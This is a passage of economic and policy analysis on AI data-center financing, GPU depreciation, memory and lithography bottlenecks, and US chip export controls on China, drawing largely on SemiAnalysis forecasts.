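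GPT-5 was about the same size as its predecessor, GPT-4o. Patel said in 2025 that OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity to serve a much larger model to its users. OpenAI's revenue still grew quickly. Patel put it at an annual rate of about $16 billion in September 2025. A year later it was approaching $50 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The Other Side of the Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

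### The payments between OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia

OpenAI had far less cash than the hyperscalers, so it needed other companies to build for it. Patel told Invest Like The Best that renting a gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year, usually on a five-year contract. OpenAI had signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle. Oracle would have to spend about $200 billion on data centers and chips, some of it borrowed, and could make $100 billion if OpenAI paid in full. Spread evenly over five years, the contract would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year, more than its revenue even in September 2026.

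Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion for each gigawatt OpenAI built. Critics called this round-tripping, because Nvidia would be giving a customer money to buy Nvidia's chips. Patel agreed that it was, to some extent. Of the $50 billion a gigawatt then cost, about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. OpenAI would still have to find $40 billion elsewhere, but a lender might be more willing to help once Nvidia had covered roughly the first year's rent.

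Patel saw the investment as a price cut that Nvidia could make without lowering its prices. He said Nvidia would hand back about half of its gross profit on each gigawatt in exchange for shares, but by his own figures the proportion is smaller. At a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $26 billion on $35 billion of sales, and the $10 billion it invested would be 38 percent of that. Even if the shares became worthless, Nvidia would keep the other $16 billion.

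In the same interview, Patel said that Nvidia carried no risk when smaller companies borrowed to buy its chips, and that everyone between Nvidia and the final user carried a lot. A year later, Nvidia had taken on some of that risk. It had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, according to *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026). Some of these require Nvidia to pay a landlord if a tenant defaults, so if a customer failed, Nvidia could now lose cash as well as future sales.

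### The bubble dispute and the life of a GPU

The investor Paul Kedrosky argued on Odd Lots in November 2025 that AI spending was a bubble, partly on the basis of how long GPUs remain useful. Michael Burry, another investor, maintains that a GPU is worth running for three years or less. Cloud companies generally spread its cost over a longer period, which lowers the expense they report each year and raises their reported profit. If Burry is right, they are substantially overstating that profit.

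Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The $40 Billion Gigawatt, and the Price of Five Years*, calculated from company filings that five-year contracts pay roughly $10 billion to $19 billion per gigawatt a year. Three years of rent at those rates would bring in $30 billion to $57 billion, less than the $60 billion it cost to build the one-gigawatt site, although the buildings would outlast the chips. Contracts of three to six months pay about $40 billion a year. At that rate the owner recovers the cost in 18 months, if new tenants keep coming at the same price. A five-year contract passes that risk to the tenant, who has to pay for old chips until the contract ends, but the owner then risks the tenant running out of money.

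Patel replied to Burry's version of the argument in the March 2026 interview. He first laid out its reasoning, which is that every two years Nvidia releases a chip with three or four times the performance at one and a half to two times the price. By that logic, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 should rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, half the hourly cost of owning it.

Instead, the price rose. Patel said he had seen AI labs agree to pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100s for two or three years. Customers could not switch to the newest chips because those were sold out, so the price depended on how much a customer could earn with an H100. That amount had risen because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4 and also cheaper to run, so the same chip produced more output and each piece of it was worth more. Patel concluded that an H100 was worth more than it had been three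 years earlier.

The $2.40 figure is the top of the range and comes from deals whose parties Patel did not name. But any price much above $1.40 contradicts the prediction that two newer generations would make the H100 unprofitable by 2026. These prices don't settle whether GPUs will keep their value for five years or more. Patel accepted that prices would fall as Burry's side expects if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its latest chip. In September 2025 he had warned neoclouds of such a fall. He said a Blackwell GPU that cost $2 an hour to own could earn as much as $4 on a six-month contract, but its price should collapse once Nvidia sold something ten times as fast for three times the money.

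The two sides disagree mainly about how long the shortage will last. Chips bought in 2023 have already paid for themselves during the shortage, but those bought in 2026 will have to recover much of their cost after 2028, when new factories should be producing. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) forecast nearly $4 trillion of cumulative spending by 2030 against just under $2 trillion of AI revenue. In that forecast, annual revenue doesn't overtake annual spending until 2032, when a GPU installed in 2026 would be six years old.

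### 2026: memory, factories and money

Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis expected Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to spend $600 billion between them that year. By October their plans added up to as much as $740 billion, according to figures reported by Fortune, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Microsoft planned about $170 billion, twice what Patel had expected for 2025. Some of this money was for later years. Patel said Google's budget included deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

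Other early forecasts of the AI hardware market were also too low. Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, found that the biggest errors came from underestimating how fast everything around the processor would have to grow.

As Patel had predicted in 2024, the limit moved back to the chip industry. He calculated that one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, takes about 61,000 wafers of processors and other logic chips and 170,000 wafers of memory. Memory makers had lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for several years. A factory takes about two years to build, so Patel expected little relief before late 2027 or 2028. He estimated that memory would account for about 30 percent of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending. Phone buyers were paying more too, because the price of the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to about $150.

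Toward 2030 he expected ASML's EUV machines to set the limit. The wafers for a gigawatt have to pass through such a machine about two million times in all. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Patel estimated that making one gigawatt of AI chips a year takes three and a half machines. He expected the world to have about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if chipmakers used them only for AI.

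At the October 2026 panel that 李 reported on, Patel named substrates, the small boards under the chip package, as one of the tightest constraints, because their Japanese makers were slow to expand. He considered the power shortage easier to solve, since a builder who cannot get a turbine can buy engines or fuel cells, while nothing can replace a memory chip. Power was still among the shortages McBee discussed on Odd Lots in 2026, though.

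Borrowing had also become harder. In 2024 Patel had argued that the AI boom was safer than the dot-com bubble because very profitable companies were paying for it and it was "not debt financed yet". Two years later the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds was close to 15 percent. At that rate, a neocloud that borrowed the full $60 billion for a gigawatt would owe $9 billion in interest in the first year, more than ten times its electricity bill. Neoclouds can borrow at lower rates against their equipment or a customer's contract, but Patel told the panel that those without a hyperscaler's promise to rent the capacity were struggling to borrow at all. Companies other than the hyperscalers accounted for nearly half of the planned construction.

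Three weeks later SemiAnalysis cut the forecasts in its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, a paid product that tracks more than 85 AI chips from 22 companies. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reported that the November 13 update lowered expected spending on AI chips by 28 percent for 2028, 41 percent for 2029 and 40 percent for 2030. The 2030 forecast fell from about $1.5 trillion to $923 billion, a figure also given in *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). The 2026 forecast stayed at $392 billion.

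SemiAnalysis gave two main reasons. The leading AI labs had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter, and investors had become warier of data centers without a hyperscaler as tenant. The firm also expected the result of the US midterm elections to delay 5.8 gigawatts of capacity, but this was a smaller factor. Most of the cut for 2030 came from lower prices. The firm reduced its 2030 forecast for the total area of silicon in AI chips by only 15 percent, so TSMC would lose far less business than Nvidia.

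The cut counts in the firm's favor because its clients have a stake in the boom. But SemiAnalysis had published the previous version only 11 days earlier, and the revision removed about $1.6 trillion of spending from 2027 to 2030. In mid-2026 Patel had told Sequoia Capital that the shortage of computing power would persist because models find new uses faster than the industry can add chips, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. The new forecast is consistent with his view of demand, but it assumes that many would-be buyers will be unable to raise the money. It still projects that spending on AI chips will more than double between 2026 and 2030.

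## Export controls and China's access to chips, 2022 to 2026

Besides limits on supply, power and money, Chinese AI companies faced US export controls. On October 7, 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines for making them. According to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its population. BIS would require a license for such sales and refuse most applications.

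Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, explained the change that month in Odd Lots' *What the US Just Did to China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022). Until then, the United States had mainly kept EUV machines out of China and cut off particular companies, such as the phone maker Huawei. The new rules applied to the whole country. They covered GPUs, tools for any factory making processors at 16 nanometers or below, and the work of US citizens and green-card holders in advanced Chinese factories. (Chipmakers name manufacturing generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations.) Miller said the aim was to stop China's progress on the most advanced chips and leave older chips mostly alone.

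Miller thought China would find it very hard to catch up. Toolmakers improve their machines by working closely with the best chip factories, and Chinese toolmakers would have only second-rate ones to work with. Miller also expected China to buy much less foreign equipment, because an incomplete production line is useless.

### How Nvidia stayed under the limits

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits at once. One was on computing speed. BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip could do each second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

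312 × 16 = 4,992

The other limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory. BIS set it at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the A100's speed.

Nvidia therefore had to reduce only one of the two, so it sold China the A800 and H800, which were an A100 and an H100 with the link cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) argued in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the cut hardly mattered, because the usual ways of dividing up a training run worked well enough at the lower speed. Between servers, even the largest H100 clusters sent only 50 gigabytes a second per GPU. A chip with ten times the H100's computing speed would have been legal if its link ran at 500 gigabytes a second.

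The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test in October 2023. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on November 17. The rule kept the computing score, renamed total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that score divided by the processor's area in square millimeters. Without a density limit, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones and joined them again in China. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS also added a lower band to catch weaker chips that were still useful for training.

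| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License required |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License required |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lower band |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lower band |

Exporters of chips in the lower band could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. Patel called the chip rule "near perfect" in *New Export Controls!* (Pagoda Capital News, 2023), a discussion on the *ChinaTalk* podcast. Days later, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars* that Nvidia could not design around the rule and would have to go back to something like its 2017 chip.

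Nvidia did design around it, with the H20. This chip does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a processor of about 814 square millimeters:

148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Both numbers fall just below the lower band. The H20 has less than half the A100's computing speed, so Patel was right that a legal chip would be far slower for training. But the rule did not limit memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, which made it good at inference. By January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia had made over a million H20s in nine months.

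### Huawei's phone chip

In late August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, had made the phone's Kirin 9000S processor at 7 nanometers. Five years earlier, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometer processors, and TSMC made them for both companies. Huawei had since lost access to TSMC, and SMIC could not buy EUV machines.

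Patel and colleagues found the chip roughly equal to Qualcomm phone chips one to two years old, and concluded that the controls were failing. Patel repeated the argument on *ChinaTalk* and in Hidden Forces' *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls On China Are Failing* (2023). Tsui (2023) reported in *Have US sanctions failed to hurt China's chip production?* that other experts disagreed over whether he was right.

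Some commentators estimated that 10 percent of SMIC's chips worked. In *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023), Patel gave three reasons to think the share was much higher. A source had reported that SMIC had only about twice as many defects per square centimeter as TSMC. Microscope images showed straight, clean wiring. Phones with the chip performed alike in benchmarks posted by their owners, whereas a poor process usually produces chips that vary. Patel admitted that all of this evidence was soft.

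The reported defect rate was 0.14 per square centimeter. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is about *e* raised to the power of minus the defect rate times the area. For a phone chip of one square centimeter and a processor the size of an H100, that gives:

e^(−0.14 × 1) ≈ 87%

e^(−0.14 × 8.1) ≈ 32%

A factory that makes phone chips well can still lose two thirds of its large AI processors to defects, though designers can rescue some of them by switching off the faulty parts.

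### The machines SMIC could still buy

SMIC made the Kirin with ASML's 1980i, an older type of lithography machine that TSMC had used for its own 7-nanometer chips. The machine cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC uses several. Patel had warned in January 2023 that SMIC would reach 7 nanometers because it could still import the 1980i.

Most other tools were even harder to control. A machine that deposits or etches material for 28-nanometer chips can often do the same at 7, so SMIC could order it for the older process and use it for the newer one. Patel told *ChinaTalk* that companies on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, could buy through shell companies, and that BIS handed out licenses "like candy". He thought the toolmakers' service engineers should have noticed the more advanced use, since anyone helping a factory deposit copper lines 36 nanometers apart should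 know that no 14-nanometer process uses that spacing.

Patel and colleagues estimated how much SMIC could make with the 15 advanced lithography machines it reportedly planned for its first 7-nanometer factory. They assumed that each could print 165 layers an hour and that a wafer needed 60 layers:

15 × 165 × 720 hours ÷ 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month

If half the processors worked, this would be enough for over 10 million H100-sized processors a year. The calculation allows no time for repairs, and half is optimistic given the reported defect rate. On the other hand, only about 40 of the 60 layers needed such good machines.

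Patel's article listed 20 things that Western governments could restrict, including lithography machines, servicing, light-sensitive chemicals, etching gases, machine parts and design software. He and his co-authors said they were not advocating any particular restriction, but that half measures would fail. On *ChinaTalk*, he compared chipmaking to a 200-piece puzzle and said China could make one missing piece for itself, but not a hundred.

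The October 2023 rules covered the 1980i, but only when the buyer would use it to make advanced chips. SMIC's older factories could still import it, and Patel expected machines to be moved between buildings. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* later described two SMIC buildings, only one of them on the Entity List, joined by an automated overhead track into what was effectively one factory.

Sales did not fall as Miller had expected. Patel and colleagues reported that in the third quarter of 2023, China provided 46 percent of ASML's revenue, and the etching company Lam Research doubled its Chinese sales from the previous quarter to almost $1.7 billion. Some of these sales were rush orders ahead of the new rules. Others were sales the United States had chosen to allow, to factories making older chips for cars and appliances. The totals therefore don't show how many machines were used to make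 7-nanometer chips.

### The A100 forecast

In the September 2023 article, Patel and his co-authors predicted that within two years Chinese companies would "easily" be able to deliver significant volumes of A100-class chips made on SMIC's 7-nanometer process. They named Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and several startups.

Huawei was the first to make a comparable chip, the Ascend 910B, which has about the same rated speed as an A100. SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC had made tens of thousands of wafers of its main processor by October 2024. Patel's prediction about the chip therefore came true almost a year early.

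The volume is harder to judge because TSMC also made Ascend processors for a customer that passed them on to Huawei. SemiAnalysis at first thought these were few compared with SMIC's output, but later estimates were in the millions. A large part of Huawei's supply therefore came through a gap in enforcement and is weak evidence of what SMIC could produce. Software was also a problem. By January 2025, DeepSeek had announced a partnership with Huawei but had done very little with Ascend chips.

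SMIC has continued to expand. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that its capacity at 7 nanometers and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions of them a year. But Huawei also needs wafers for phones, and each Ascend needs HBM. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis considered memory the tighter limit. Chinese buyers had stockpiled foreign HBM before the United States restricted its export in December 2024, and the memory maker CXMT was still trying to produce its own. HBM was not among the 20 items on Patel's 2023 list.

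Patel and his co-authors also expected SMIC to make a true 5-nanometer chip in 2025 or 2026 without EUV. They estimated that the extra exposures this requires would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer. The whole wafer would therefore cost only about 17 or 18 percent more, before counting additional defects, and a government that wants the chips badly enough can subsidize that increase.

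### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI lab that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before answering, and it roughly matched a model OpenAI had announced four months earlier. By January 27, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value that day.

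Investors had read that DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, for about $6 million. If a good model cost so little, AI companies might need far fewer GPUs. Gregory Allen of CSIS explained the figure to a House committee in his *Written Testimony*. DeepSeek had multiplied about 2.79 million H800 GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Allen pointed out that this covered only the final training run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments and all the later training.

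Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and many H20s. High-Flyer used some of these GPUs for trading. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. These figures are much less certain than Allen's, and Patel and his colleagues said they were confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

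The two sets of numbers do not conflict. Ten thousand H800s could finish 2.79 million GPU-hours in 12 days, so one training run might use a small part of what the lab owned. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported its costs, and a rough check supports this. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token:

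6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At full rated speed, H800s could do about 9.9 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in 2.79 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek would have needed about a third of that, so its chips would have run at an ordinary level of efficiency.

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that export controls cannot work, because the lab had good chips. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before there were any controls. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late October 2023, when the US government applied the new license requirement to them ahead of schedule. Patel and colleagues blamed the size of DeepSeek's cluster on the delay in ending those sales.

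The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought DeepSeek's extraordinary efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls, which forced the lab to make do with less. That may be part of the explanation, but AI developers everywhere were becoming more efficient. Patel and his co-authors cited estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, it would have more than halved in the seven months between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o and that of V3, which beat it. They also noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, which received much less attention than R1 did.

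DeepSeek's most useful idea for cutting running costs was to compress what a model stores about the conversation so far, reducing that memory by about 93 percent. Patel and his co-authors expected American labs to copy such methods almost immediately and spend the savings on larger models. They reported that H100 rental prices were already rising, contrary to the fears of Nvidia's shareholders.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

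At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had given local rivals more energy and government support. A member of Congress had passed on a similar warning in response to the 2022 rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage and would keep the controls as narrow as it could.

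Huang has a point that a Chinese AI company able to buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, and that its orders fund Nvidia's research. But China was already subsidizing its chip industry heavily before 2022, as Miller told Odd Lots, and would probably have continued without the controls. Lost sales to China also cost Nvidia less while its chips were scarce, because other customers were waiting for them. They cost more when Nvidia has already built chips that only China wants, as in 2025, when it took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20s it could not sell.

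Patel thought leaky controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and left it the tools to do so. Tighter limits on equipment would address that problem. Huang's criticism was different, and selling China more GPUs would address it.

Since 2025 the US government has changed its policy on selling GPUs to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 there now required a license. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider such sales case by case. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly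 seven times that of the H20.

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the chip controls to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, to stop them from filling data centers abroad with GPUs they could not import into China. But Jordan Schneider, host of *ChinaTalk*, pointed out in October that a company like Tencent could still rent the same chips from Amazon. A cloud company can cut off a customer if the US government orders it to, but the government cannot take back an H200 that is already in China.
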